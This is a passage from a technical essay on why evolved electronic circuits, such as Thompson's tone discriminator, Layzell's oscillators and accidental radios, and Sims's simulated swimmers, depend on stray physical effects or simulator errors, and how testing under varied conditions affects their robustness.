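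So a leak of this type would fit the slowly charging capacitance that Thompson and Layzell had in mind, but this identification is far from certain. The formulas describe silicon in general, not this particular chip, and Thompson tested only two temperatures outside the range used in evolution. Temperature could also have changed how much stored charge was needed to switch part A from one pattern to the other, in which case the shift would not measure the leak alone. Without knowing C, ΔV or I, nobody can check whether a realistic leak would take the 110 to 310 microseconds that the switching band implies.

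### How much of the brittleness each explanation can claim

The search seems to have caused most of the loss on moving to another part of the chip, at least if each site may have its own configuration. The original circuit lost 7%, but a relative already in the population lost only 0.1%. If the relative used the same physics, then under the earlier split the coupling caused at most 0.1 percentage points of the loss and the search caused at least 6.9.

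Differences in gate speed could plausibly explain a small mismatch between sites. The second stage of the circuit relies on precise delays, and gate speeds vary even between chips of the same model. Whitley and colleagues loaded an identical hand-made oscillator onto four modern FPGAs and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. If delays varied by even a few per cent across Thompson's chip, a design tuned for one region might well be slightly off in another, and changing a few bits could then correct it. This is also an inference, since nobody measured the relevant delays in both regions.

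The verdict is less clear if one configuration has to work everywhere. Thompson reports a perfect circuit for each region but no single circuit that was perfect in both. The search never had a reason to find one, so its absence doesn't count for much against the coupling. (Thompson's later runs on several chips at once address this more directly, and a later section covers them.)

The coupling is a more plausible explanation for the dependence on temperature. The two tones are a factor of 10 apart, and the switching band at 31.2°C covers a factor of 2.8, so the band can drift by a total factor of about 3.6 between them. If it drifts by 7.4% to 9% per degree, the circuit has a working range of roughly 15 to 18 degrees, which is wider than the 10 degrees the search tested.

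A better design using the same timing effect could have a narrower switching band. Ideally, the band would shrink to a single frequency, which could drift by the full factor of 10, giving a working range 27 to 32 degrees wide. Thompson's circuit achieved about 55% of that range, and the search might be responsible for the missing 45%. But even the ideal design would fail over the 0 to 70°C range that manufacturers commonly specify for commercial chips. Over a range wider than about 30 degrees, the coupling itself drifts too much, and more testing would help only if it led to a design that corrects for the drift.

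This limit depends on the task as well as the physics. If the tones were a factor of 100 apart, the ideal range would be twice as wide for the same drift. The limit also assumes that the circuit has no thermostat and no second element whose drift could correct for the first. Gate delay might serve as that second element, since it changes so little by comparison.

Not knowing the mechanism matters most for predicting how the circuit would behave on other chips. If the timer is a leak, its speed could differ a good deal from chip to chip, because leakage often depends on small defects. At 31.2°C, the timer could run about 2.3 times too fast or 1.5 times too slow before a tone reached the switching band, but nobody knows whether ordinary chips vary by less than that. Thompson and Layzell also could not build the effect on purpose, though their copies may have failed only because they had not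 found the right ingredient. The best performance any design could get from this coupling therefore remains unknown.

Measuring the switching band at many temperatures on several chips would help distinguish the effects of leakage from those of the coupling. If leakage sets the timing, the switching frequencies should rise by nearly the same percentage per degree on every chip, even if some chips start higher than others. A single measurement of each chip would then be enough to predict its behaviour at other temperatures. If the percentage varied widely between chips, calibration would be much harder and the coupling would be a more likely cause.

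The original chips are now hard to find because the manufacturer discontinued the series soon after these experiments. But in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) evolved a new tone discriminator on a modern FPGA, which they could reconfigure more than 130 times as often as earlier set-ups allowed. Temperature tests would be much easier to run on circuits like theirs, although a new circuit on a new chip may keep time differently.

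## What were the evolved oscillators and the accidental radio relying on?

Nobody has identified the effect that let the tone circuit measure time, partly because a probe could not reach inside the chip. Layzell built a board for evolving circuits from ordinary transistors so that he could probe almost any point in them. Several of the circuits that evolved on it failed in odd ways, and in some cases he and Bird traced the failure to a particular object in the laboratory. Knowing the cause makes it easier to judge whether a designer could have made the same effect dependable, and what that would have required.

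### The evolvable motherboard

In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) describes a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that can connect the pins of up to six plug-in boards in any combination. The boards carry components such as transistors. A desktop computer sets all the switches in less than a millisecond, and there are about 10⁴²⁰ possible settings.

A closed switch acts like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. Layzell's first experiment exploited the resistance. He started the search with a poor design of his own, a one-transistor NOT gate (a circuit that outputs high for a low input and low for a high one). Over 470 generations its score tripled, although the transistor stayed connected in much the same way. The main change was that all five spare paths were now connected in parallel to the 0-volt line, which lowered the resistance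 on that side of the circuit.

Layzell included the switches to make connections, so using their resistance to build a gate was an exploit, but there is no obvious reason for it to be brittle. The gate depends largely on the ratio between the resistances of two groups of switches, and that ratio should stay about the same if warming raises all the resistances together. Layzell does not report testing this.

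### An oscillator without capacitors

An ordinary oscillator keeps time by letting a capacitor discharge through a resistor. Slow oscillators need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so manufacturers usually put them outside the chip, at some expense. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors.

Loops of logic gates tend to oscillate by themselves, but a network of transistors does so only at precise operating voltages, which random wiring almost never produces. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and found that this gave the search too little to start from. He therefore rewarded the size of the output even when it was only noise. Bird and Layzell used this score:

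fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f its average frequency, over 20 samples spread across 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest frequency reading to the highest, f_min / f_max, rewards a steady frequency. The constant k converts frequency into voltage, with 25 kHz equal to 3 volts. If f was 60 Hz or less, the circuit's score was just a. Layzell chose that cut-off to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz, so he had already guarded against one outside signal.

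Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator that came within 1% of the target frequency and had an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

### How some circuits became radios

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, showed that their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The signals were steady enough to earn a good score over 2 milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

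A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, since an ordinary input would drain the weak signal. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. They led to a nominally open switch with an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also responded to people, which supports this explanation. Their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was electrically connected to earth.

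Bird and Layzell attribute the radios to the reward for amplitude. Judging by the formula, this reward seems to have mattered mostly at the start, because the frequency converter did not register signals below 10 millivolts, and a circuit scored nothing for frequency until it had amplified something past that level. If the formula counts amplitude in volts, an output of 50 millivolts adds only 0.05 to the score, while the frequency term can add 3. Past the threshold, a picked-up signal could score nearly as well as a real oscillation. A radio with an output of 30 millivolts, an average frequency of 24 kHz and a lowest reading 90% of its highest would score about 2.6, compared with 3.1 for a perfectly steady 25 kHz oscillator with an output of 100 millivolts.

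Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that produced the required steady output in a strange way. But the radios that Bird and Layzell describe were never steady oscillators, even near the PCs. A longer sample of their output might have shown this without any change to the surroundings.

Bird and Layzell report no trial with the PCs switched off. We can safely assume the radios would have failed, because they would have had no signal to amplify. The search was unlikely to reveal this dependence because it ran on a PC, which had to be on during every test.

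A designer who knew what these circuits were doing could make reception very dependable by adding a proper aerial and a filter for the wanted frequency. However, no improvement to the receiver would make a PC transmit at 25 kHz. The designer would have to supply a transmitter, which needs its own oscillator, or find one that somebody else runs, as radio-controlled clocks do with broadcasts from national time services. Where there is no suitable transmitter, every receiver fails, so this loss is coupling-caused unless the rules allow the designer to provide the signal.

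### Different transistors

The successful oscillators depended on their particular components. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%, although the circuits had originally come within 1% of the target.

Transistors of the same type can differ a lot. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, whose gain (roughly, how much it multiplies a current) is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of one BC109 can build an amplifier around it with only two external resistors, but the amplifier would fail with a different BC109. Engineers normally use a circuit that works with any gain above some minimum, but it needs about four times as many external components.

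It isn't clear whether a similar change would have rescued the evolved oscillators, because nobody worked out how they kept time. Probing a typical one showed that it did not use beats, unlike the simulated 100-gate oscillator. A simulation with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. They thought the switches almost certainly played an important part, but even on this board they could probe only the switches' connections, not the circuitry inside them.

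A designer could also tune each finished circuit to the right frequency. This requires less understanding, but the designer has to measure each circuit and include a way to tune it, and the tuning lasts only as long as the components keep their values. Without a working example or a known mechanism, we don't know how much of the 30% comes from search and how much from coupling.

### The missing path to ground

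One of Layzell's NOT gates stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe it. The gate had evolved from random wiring with two transistors available, and its output was nearly perfect. But it had no connection to the board's 0-volt line, so in theory it should not have worked. The current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope, whose input acts like a 10-million-ohm resistor. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit worked in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

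Based on the simulation, a designer could repair the circuit by replacing the oscilloscope with a 10-million-ohm resistor. The gate would still use a weak path to ground, so the coupling would be the same, and the resistor would cost almost nothing. Nearly all of the loss was therefore caused by the search, provided that the rules allow one more resistor. The search had no simple way to make this repair itself, because each switch had a resistance of about 50 ohms when closed and at least 100 million ohms when open.

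Other test rigs have caused similar trouble. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's research group on evolvable systems, described experiments in which the researchers accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Fixing the wire often disabled many of the most promising circuits, according to Salon. The article gives no measurements and doesn't describe the fault. If the wire had too much resistance, a designer could reproduce the effect with a resistor in the supply line, but an intermittent connection would be much harder to reproduce.

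### The soldering iron and the starting state

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering on the mains, so the disturbance that reached the circuits must have been tiny.

Unlike the radios, which used signals from the PCs, the oscillators didn't need a signal from the iron. Reloading its configuration from the computer made a stopped oscillator work again, whether the iron was on or off. Unplugging the iron had apparently sent a brief jolt through the power supply and knocked the circuit out of oscillation.

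In further tests, the oscillation did not start if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell inferred that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, which arose only when the switches closed in a particular sequence. Two stable states in the same wiring, one oscillating and one silent, would explain both failures. The usual loading order would leave the circuit in the oscillating state, and a jolt could push it into the silent one. The tone circuit was less vulnerable to this problem because every high pulse returned it to the same logic state.

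If the oscillator was missing a charge, a designer who knew where it belonged could add a small start-up circuit to supply it. Even without knowing, a designer could monitor the output and reload the switches in the original order whenever the oscillation stopped. Reloading takes less than a millisecond, so the oscillator would lose fewer than 25 cycles, plus any lost before the monitor detected the stop. Layzell's computer could already monitor the output and reload the switches, but a product would need its own controller, which might well cost more than the capacitor that the experiment was meant to avoid.

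The search caused at least part of the failure, since a monitor would recover most of the lost performance without changing the circuit's physics. The search did not select for oscillators that could restart themselves, because it scored each candidate for a few milliseconds after loading and surviving a disturbance did not affect the score.

### Oscillators on FPGAs

At Bell Labs, Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous used FPGAs to evolve oscillators that came close to their target frequencies. The oscillators were sensitive to the individual chip, which is another case of component variation, like the swapped transistors. They were also sensitive to temperature, so the same chip could behave differently over time.

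The way the researchers measured frequency may have added to the problem. *Evolving oscillators in silico* reports that the circuits met their goal by aliasing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency. Aliasing makes a fast signal look slower because the instrument takes readings too far apart. For example, if a program reads a 30 kHz wave 40,000 times a second, the readings look like those from a 10 kHz wave, so a circuit with a 10 kHz target could get a perfect score by running at 30 kHz. Bird and Layzell's frequency converter prevented this error.

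An alias also exaggerates drift. If the 30 kHz wave speeds up by 1%, both it and the apparent frequency shift by 300 Hz, which is 3% of 10 kHz. A circuit running at n times the target frequency will show n times the percentage drift. Some of the reported sensitivity could therefore have come from the measurement, if the researchers tracked the changes with the same sampling. An oscillator running at the target frequency would not show this extra drift, even if it was made from the same gates.

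The Bell Labs researchers also found that running the transistors below their specified voltage often increased the number and quality of the solutions. Lower voltages generally slow gates down, which may have made the target frequencies easier to reach. They also take the chip outside the range in which its manufacturer guarantees its behavior, so solutions found this way might be harder to reproduce.

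Whitley and colleagues saw larger changes on a modern FPGA. Their evolved oscillator, which did not work on two other chips, ran at about 30 kHz on a third, far from its original frequency. On its home chip, warming to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit recovered by itself when it cooled, so unlike the soldering-iron oscillators, it had not lost a starting state. After the chip was refrigerated to 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to resume its normal output as the chip warmed up.

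However, the same team's hand-made oscillator ran at similar frequencies on all four chips they tried, so ordinary differences in gate speed don't seem to fully explain the two dead chips. The hand-made oscillator was a simple ring of gates that didn't have to produce a slow rhythm, so it doesn't show how well a better version of the evolved circuit would perform.

### Were these circuits specialists?

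Much of this evidence fits Bird and Layzell's comparison of evolved circuits with specialist organisms in stable habitats. The NOT gate evolved with an oscilloscope attached, the oscillators with one set of transistors, and the radios near working PCs. Each circuit came to depend on something the tests had not varied.

But circuits do not always come to depend on conditions that stayed constant while they evolved. When Layzell replaced the transistor board of the NOT gate that needed the oscilloscope, the gate's scores were almost identical, although the search had tested neither the gate nor the oscillators on more than one set of transistors. The gate probably tolerated the change because a NOT gate pushes its output close to one extreme or the other, so extra gain makes little difference, while in an oscillator any change in timing alters the frequency.

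Layzell later evolved another NOT gate that did not rely on the oscilloscope. It used eight of the ten available transistors and failed if he unplugged any one of the eight. He then rescored all 50 members of the final population with a transistor removed. Whichever one he removed, at least one member scored above 75% of the maximum, and the same was true in almost every case when he removed two. A population can therefore contain circuits that cope with a change that did not occur during their evolution, even if its best member cannot. Layzell suggested that a manufacturer might make evolved circuits portable by installing a population instead of a single design.

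Comparing the circuits to efficient specialists also implies that they benefited from being narrow. The radios did, because their scores depended on the PCs' signals. The soldering-iron oscillators may not have, since there is no sign that needing a particular loading order improved their output. That dependence may have survived only because it didn't lower their scores during the tests. If so, removing it might not reduce performance much, whereas a true specialist would have to give up some of its advantage to become more general.

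Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, accept that constraining the search would make circuits more robust, but they warn that it would also rule out unconventional designs, including new kinds of sensor. Some circuits, however, could be made more robust while keeping their strange designs. The NOT gate would need one resistor, and the soldering-iron oscillators would need a way to restart. The radios are the exception, because even a more robust receiver would need someone to keep transmitting.

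## Did testing under varied conditions make evolved circuits robust?

Repeating a blind search with wider testing and no other changes would directly measure how much brittleness narrow testing causes. Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, came close to this by letting the tone circuit's final population evolve further on five chips at once. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, ran another search under varied conditions. Both searches produced more robust circuits, but the second also provided a clock, and the resulting circuit used it, so its success is little evidence of whether the original timing effect could work reliably.

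### The operational envelope

For the 1998 experiment, Thompson specified the range of conditions in which a circuit had to work, as manufacturers do for their products. Gordon and Bentley's survey *On Evolvable Hardware* lists the parameters of this "operational envelope": temperature, supply voltage, variations in fabrication, the chip's packaging, the surrounding electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. All of them affected the original tone circuit.

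Thompson used five chips, though he had once planned to use about ten. He kept them at the limits of the envelope in an apparatus that, according to Whitley and colleagues, he named the Evolvatron. He started the search from the evolved population rather than from random strings, so the first circuits already separated the tones and used the unidentified timing effect.

Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness evolved in four out of five cases", but they don't define a case. If the cases are the five chips, then a circuit worked on four of them and failed on one that had been part of its own testing. That would be an improvement, but a poor basis for a product. If the cases are separate runs of the search, then four of the five runs produced a circuit that worked under the varied conditions. That would be a better result, but five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.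 A standard 95% confidence interval for four successes in five runs extends from about 28% to 99%.

Either reading counts against the idea that the coupling caused all of the brittleness. The starting population had no clock, and Gordon and Bentley mention none in this experiment. If there was none, the sturdier circuits still had to rely on the natural behaviour of the chip's components to keep time. They may have switched to a different stray effect. Clamping their cells, or trying to simulate them, would help show whether they did.

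Gordon and Bentley don't give the temperatures of the hottest and coldest chips, which would be more informative than the number of cases. The earlier estimate, based on Thompson's temperature data, was that even an ideal design using the original timing effect would work over only about 30 degrees unless it corrected for the drift. If the robust circuits covered 20 degrees, they would fit that estimate, but if they covered 60, either the estimate was wrong or the blind search had found a way to compensate.

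### A robust circuit that used a clock

In 2000 the task was again to distinguish 1 kHz from 10 kHz, but Thompson and Layzell supplied a 6 MHz oscillator signal that the evolving circuit could use but did not have to. Evolution could also set each cell either to wait for the clock or to respond immediately, according to *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student lecture slides on the experiment (Silva and Floriano, 2009).

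The slides describe a simpler search than the one that produced the original circuit. It kept a single circuit instead of a population of 50. At each step, the program picked a cell at random and changed the setting of one of its ten multiplexers, and did this three times. It then tested the new circuit on four FPGAs and undid the changes if the score had fallen. The score for chip c was:

E(c) = |sum of readings at 1 kHz − sum of readings at 10 kHz| / 2T − P(c)

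Dividing by 2T scales the sums to the length of the test. P(c) penalizes an output that keeps switching while the input tone stays the same. The formula apparently allows one switch per tone without penalty, since the output has to change when the tone does. The original score had no such penalty, so an occasional brief spike lowered a circuit's score very little.

The circuit's overall score was its lowest score on any of the four chips. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70, but its lowest score is 0, so selecting on the lowest score favours the second, which works on all four chips. The disadvantage is that improving on any chip except the worst one leaves the overall score unchanged, so selection does not favour the improvement.

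According to Silva and Floriano, the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. Gordon and Bentley report that it used the clock and that a digital simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit. The original tone circuit had never worked in simulation. An ordinary digital simulator includes gates and delays but no slow leakage, so a circuit that works in simulation, as this one did, can work without that kind of coupling.

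The clock made the task much easier. At 6 MHz, a high pulse lasts about 300 ticks in the 10 kHz tone and 3,000 in the 1 kHz tone. A human designer could count the ticks with nine flip-flops (one-bit memories), which overflow at 512, and treat a pulse as long if the count overflowed. Temperature would also barely affect the count, since a typical crystal oscillator drifts by about 0.01% or less between 0 and 70°C, whereas the original circuit's timing seems to have shifted by more than 7% per degree.

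The evolved circuit was less orderly than a counter designed by hand. Silva and Floriano claim that nobody can explain exactly why it works, although a faithful simulation lets an engineer inspect every signal. In the simulation, the researchers saw many transients, the brief pulses that conventional designers wait out before using a result. Gordon and Bentley write that this led Thompson to suggest that evolution can find circuits that human designers would not think to look for, but that still obey the digital abstraction and gain its robustness.

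The two experiments changed different things:

| | One chip on one bench | Several chips under varied conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No clock | Original tone circuit, which worked over about 10°C | 1998 search, with some robustness in four of five cases |
| 6 MHz clock available | No run in this series | 2000 search, whose circuit used the clock |

The empty cell matters because a search with a clock and only one chip might also have produced a robust circuit. Counting ticks is a relatively easy way to solve the task, and a circuit that counts them would work on other chips even if the search had tested it on only one. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 2000 circuit's robustness came from the varied testing and how much from the clock.

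The 2000 circuit used a different coupling, so its result doesn't show how well the original coupling could perform. It suggests that a search can find a dependable coupling, when one is available, without a model of the physics. The program didn't represent drift or leakage, but any circuit that used an unstable effect to time the tones risked a low score on at least one of the four chips.

That is a complete success for anyone who only wants a working tone detector. In the argument about exploits, though, it counts more for the objection, because the search became reliable by giving up the strange physics. The 1998 search is better evidence that circuits relying on the strange physics can be made more robust, but less is known about what its circuits did.

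### Other ways to make a blind search prefer robust designs

Experimenters can also vary whether they score a circuit on hardware or in simulation. Stoica and colleagues evolved networks of transistors on real hardware and found that some of them did not work in simulation. According to Gordon and Bentley, Stoica's group addressed this by scoring some circuits in each generation on the hardware and others in a simulator. The group called this mixtrinsic evolution, after the field's terms for testing on hardware (intrinsic) and in simulation (extrinsic).

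The method works because offspring inherit their parents' exploits. A circuit that relies on an effect missing from the simulator can score well on the hardware and reproduce, but some of its descendants will eventually be tested in the simulator and score badly. If each circuit is equally likely to get either test, a single line of descent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding the simulator for ten generations. Likewise, a circuit that relies on an effect found only in the simulator will fail whenever it is tested on the hardware.

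Like the search with a clock, mixtrinsic evolution tends to make circuits robust by removing unusual couplings. An effect can survive only if it exists both on the chip and in the simulator, so an engineer who wanted to keep an unmodelled coupling would first have to understand it well enough to simulate it.

Stoica and colleagues also suggested the opposite approach, rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and on hardware. This would give engineers candidate physical effects to investigate that the simulator leaves out, though it wouldn't make the discoveries reliable. Engineers would still have to separate useful effects from random noise and simulator faults, which would also produce differences.

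Forbidding a coupling from the start takes less testing than selecting against it. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory evolved logic circuits for a chip that would wear out after roughly 10,000 rewrites, too few for a long search on the chip. So they scored the circuits in a logic simulator, and they banned feedback loops so that no circuit could depend on the exact timing of its gates. Gordon and Bentley explain that this made the circuits behave identically in simulation and on the chip, apart from a short delay before the output settled. The ban came from human knowledge of circuits and replaced a great many tests on different chips, but it also excluded anything like the tone circuit.

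Blind search may also produce some kinds of robustness without extra tests. Thompson argued that evolution tends to settle on designs whose near neighbours also score well, because most offspring differ from their parents by a few mutations. Such a design should tolerate a fault that has the same effect as a mutation. He examined a robot controller whose instructions were stored in memory, where a stuck memory bit has much the same effect as a flipped bit in the genome. Gordon and Bentley report that the controller was quite robust to such faults, although Thompson had no similar controllers designed by other means to compare it with.

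This argument doesn't extend easily to temperature. A mutation changes a few cells, but warming a chip changes the timing and leakage of every cell, so a circuit could tolerate any single mutation and still fail when the chip warms up.

### Evolved circuits on modern chips

Whitley and colleagues tested whether circuits evolved on newer FPGAs would also depend on the particular chip and its temperature. Before evolving anything, they measured how much the chips differed. They linked all 96 available cells of a Lattice iCE40 chip by hand into a ring oscillator, with each cell's output feeding the next. Its frequency varied by nearly 6% across four chips, all at their normal operating temperature in a 20°C room.

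No search was involved, so that spread is a baseline for the variation to expect in any circuit. It may understate the problem for evolved circuits, however, because a signal that passes through 96 cells averages out many of the random differences between them. If those differences are independent, their percentage effect on the ring is only about a tenth of their effect on a single cell. A circuit that depends on the exact delay of three or four cells could therefore vary more than the ring did.

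The team scored its evolved pulse oscillator on only one chip at one temperature, so the oscillator's poor results on other chips don't count against varied scoring. The way they scored it may have made matters worse. A microcontroller counted how many times per second the output rose past 2 volts, and the score was:

fitness = 1 / |target frequency − measured frequency|

The best score climbed to 25% of its maximum over 70 generations, then jumped to the maximum within five more. On the plotted scale, where the maximum is 1, those scores correspond to errors of 4 Hz and 1 Hz. But when the researchers measured the finished circuit repeatedly on its home chip, it missed the target by as much as 100 Hz. The last part of the search may therefore have selected lucky readings more than better circuits.

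An oscilloscope showed that the frequency was so unstable because the output stayed high most of the time and dipped at irregular intervals. The counter registered each recovery as a pulse, and the score depended on the number of pulses in a second, not on their spacing. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce a steady rhythm. Some of the instability could therefore have come from a weak test of oscillation, which testing on more chips or at more temperatures would not have corrected.

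### Evolving again after the temperature changes

NASA has a practical interest in this problem because electronics on Venus would have to work above 470°C, and on Neptune below −220°C. In much of the work at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, researchers evolved a new circuit when the old one stopped working, rather than looking, as Thompson did, for one circuit that tolerates every temperature.

Tech Briefs, which publishes short accounts of NASA research, describes an AND gate evolved for 27°C. It gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C, and the engineers then evolved a new one for 180°C. In other experiments, the laboratory recovered the functions of rectifiers, amplifiers and filters on a programmable chip at temperatures up to 280°C.

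These results show that the hot components could still do the job in some arrangement, but not that a single arrangement could do it at both temperatures. The proposal in Tech Briefs was to cover a very wide temperature range with several circuits, each responsible for part of it, which suggests the engineers didn't expect one circuit to be enough.

When heat degrades a fixed circuit because of the physics it relies on, a system that can load a new circuit may be able to avoid the loss. The system must detect the change and have either a stored replacement or a way to run and score a new search on site. The computer that runs the search must also keep working in the heat or sit somewhere cooler.

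For the tone circuit, this might have taken fairly little memory and time. Its estimated working range was 15 to 18 degrees, so four or five configurations could cover 0 to 70°C if evolution could find an equally good circuit for each band. At 1,800 bits each, they would need about a kilobyte of memory. Thompson's relocated population had recovered in 100 generations, or about seven hours. If populations adapted to temperature changes as quickly, producing the extra configurations would take a day or two for each chip. That would be reasonable for a spacecraft but not for a factory making thousands of chips, unless the configurations also worked on other chips.

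### The cost of wider testing and the conditions it misses

The original tone search ran 250,000 tests in about two weeks. Testing every candidate on five chips would take about ten weeks with one set of equipment, or about two weeks with five sets running in parallel.

Testing combinations of conditions takes much longer. If each of the seven parameters in Thompson's envelope had just two extremes, there would be 128 combinations, and testing every candidate under all of them, one after another, would take about five years. Five chips can represent at most five of the 128.

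Experimenters don't necessarily need to test every combination of extremes. If failures come from at most two parameters acting together, such as heat and low voltage, they need only six well-chosen set-ups, the fewest that can include every pair of extremes at least once. A failure that requires three or more particular extremes could still go unnoticed.

Faster hardware would also shorten the search. Loading a configuration took Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds. If the 130-fold speed-up in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* applied to that figure, loading would take under 30 milliseconds. With ten bursts of tone lasting 10 milliseconds each, the search would take about seven weeks instead of five years, not counting the time needed to change the conditions. But shorter tests are less likely to catch slow drift or occasional faults.

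Another scheme is to test each candidate on just one randomly chosen set-up, as in mixtrinsic evolution. This takes no more tests than using a single set-up throughout, and successful families of circuits are still tested under many conditions over the generations. The scores become less reliable, because a bad circuit tested on an easy chip may outscore a good one tested on a hard chip. Whitley and colleagues considered it impossible to speed up their search by spreading it over several nominally identical chips, but the differences between chips would be useful in a search for robust circuits.

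Some evidence suggests that changing the sample of test inputs every generation doesn't always work. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers while testing it on only some of the possible inputs. Gordon and Bentley report that the search failed to find a general solution even when each generation received a new random selection. They contrast this with Thompson's success in varying operating conditions.

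One likely reason is that neighbouring temperatures resemble each other more than different multiplication problems do. A circuit that works at 20°C and 30°C will probably work at 25°C, but a circuit that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly may still get 6 by 7 wrong. Testing a few conditions is most informative when performance changes smoothly between them.

Testing at the extremes is also sufficient only if the conditions in between are no harder. As far as anyone can tell, this was true of the tone circuit, because warming steadily raised its switching frequencies. It could be false for a circuit that relies on the beat between two pulse trains. If the two drift at different rates, one could run 4 kHz slower than the other when the chip is cold and 4 kHz faster when it is hot. The beat would be 4 kHz at both extremes, so the circuit would pass both tests, but at some temperature in between the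 two frequencies would be equal and the beat would disappear.

Tests also sample operating time poorly. Some systems behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly without any outside disturbance. A search that scores each candidate on a few seconds of behavior can't select against these delayed changes, however many chips it uses.

Checking the finished circuit takes much less testing than widening the search, because it involves one design instead of 250,000. If a circuit works on 300 randomly chosen chips that played no part in its evolution, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it would fail on no more than 1% of similar chips. At five seconds per chip, the tone test would take 25 minutes, although obtaining the chips might take much longer. The result applies only to the conditions tested.

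Experimenters may never think to vary some important conditions. Layzell would have had little reason to test circuits with his oscilloscope disconnected or a soldering iron on the next bench unplugged, until circuits failed when someone unplugged them. Testing the NOT gate on 100 transistor boards at ten temperatures would not have revealed the missing path to ground if the oscilloscope had been attached in all 1,000 trials.

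## Are simulator exploits brittle for either reason?

Real chips warm up, age and pick up interference, so an exploit evolved on hardware can fail even on the bench where it evolved. A simulator usually gives exactly the same output whenever it runs with the same inputs, so an exploit of a numerical error can work every time inside the simulator and never outside it. Neither explanation of brittleness considered so far fits this case well. The coupling the exploit relies on exists only in the simulator, so the exploit doesn't fail because the coupling is weak or noisy. It doesn't fail because of the search either, since no other design could have used the same error in the real world.

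The earlier split of the loss does not work well for simulator exploits because it relies on M, the best average score that any design using the same coupling achieves under the conditions of use. If the design will be used in the same simulator, the exploit may lose nothing. If it is meant for a real robot, no design can use the coupling there, so M is undefined. Calling the whole loss coupling-caused would hide a practical difference. Shielding, calibration or feedback might make a real coupling usable despite drift with heat, but they can't help when the coupling exists only in a program's arithmetic. Model-only exploits therefore need their own category.

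### How a coarse time step creates energy

The twitching swimmers came from Karl Sims's 1994 work on virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion in separate time steps, and Lehman and colleagues report that it worked well for typical motion. Euler's method assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step.

A weight on a spring shows how this assumption can create energy. The weight is 1 kg, the spring pulls with 100 newtons per metre of stretch, and the simulator uses steps of 0.01 seconds.

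1. Someone stretches the spring by 10 cm and lets go. The weight is still, and the spring stores ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules.
2. The simulator moves the weight by its starting speed times the length of the step. The starting speed is zero, so the weight stays at 10 cm.
3. The simulator also applies the spring's pull of 10 newtons for 0.01 seconds, which gives the weight a speed of 0.1 metres per second and 0.005 joules of kinetic energy.
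4. The total is now 0.505 joules, 1% more than at the start.

A real weight would have moved slightly inwards while it sped up, and the spring would have lost as much energy as the weight gained. The simulator added the speed but left the spring fully stretched.

The same thing happens at every later step. If the weight swings at ω radians per second, each step of length h multiplies its energy by exactly 1 + h²ω². Over T seconds there are T/h steps, so the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hω²T). In this example ω is 10, or about 1.6 swings per second. The table shows the factor by which the energy grows in one simulated second, which should be 1.

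| Swings per second | Step of 0.01 s | Step of 0.005 s | Step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.001 |
| 1.6 | 2.70 | 1.65 | 1.11 |
| 3.2 | 50.5 | 7.3 | 1.49 |

Halving the step halves the exponent, but doubling the swing rate quadruples it. A programmer who tested only slow motion would see an error of about 1% and might reasonably accept it, while the energy of a creature that twitched 20 times as fast would grow fifty-fold. A limb isn't a perfect spring, so the numbers are only an illustration, but this may help explain why selection for speed favoured quick twitches.

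Sims's published simulator instead used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces several times within each step and shortens the step when the estimated error is too large. For the weight above, a standard method of this type with the same 0.01-second step would lose only about one part in 70 million of the energy per step. A creature could not benefit from this error because it removes energy.

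An engineer who knew the formula could design an excellent swimmer for the faulty simulator, with light, stiff limbs to make ω as large as possible. The formula wouldn't help them build a real swimmer, because real limbs don't move in steps.

### Energy from overlapping bodies

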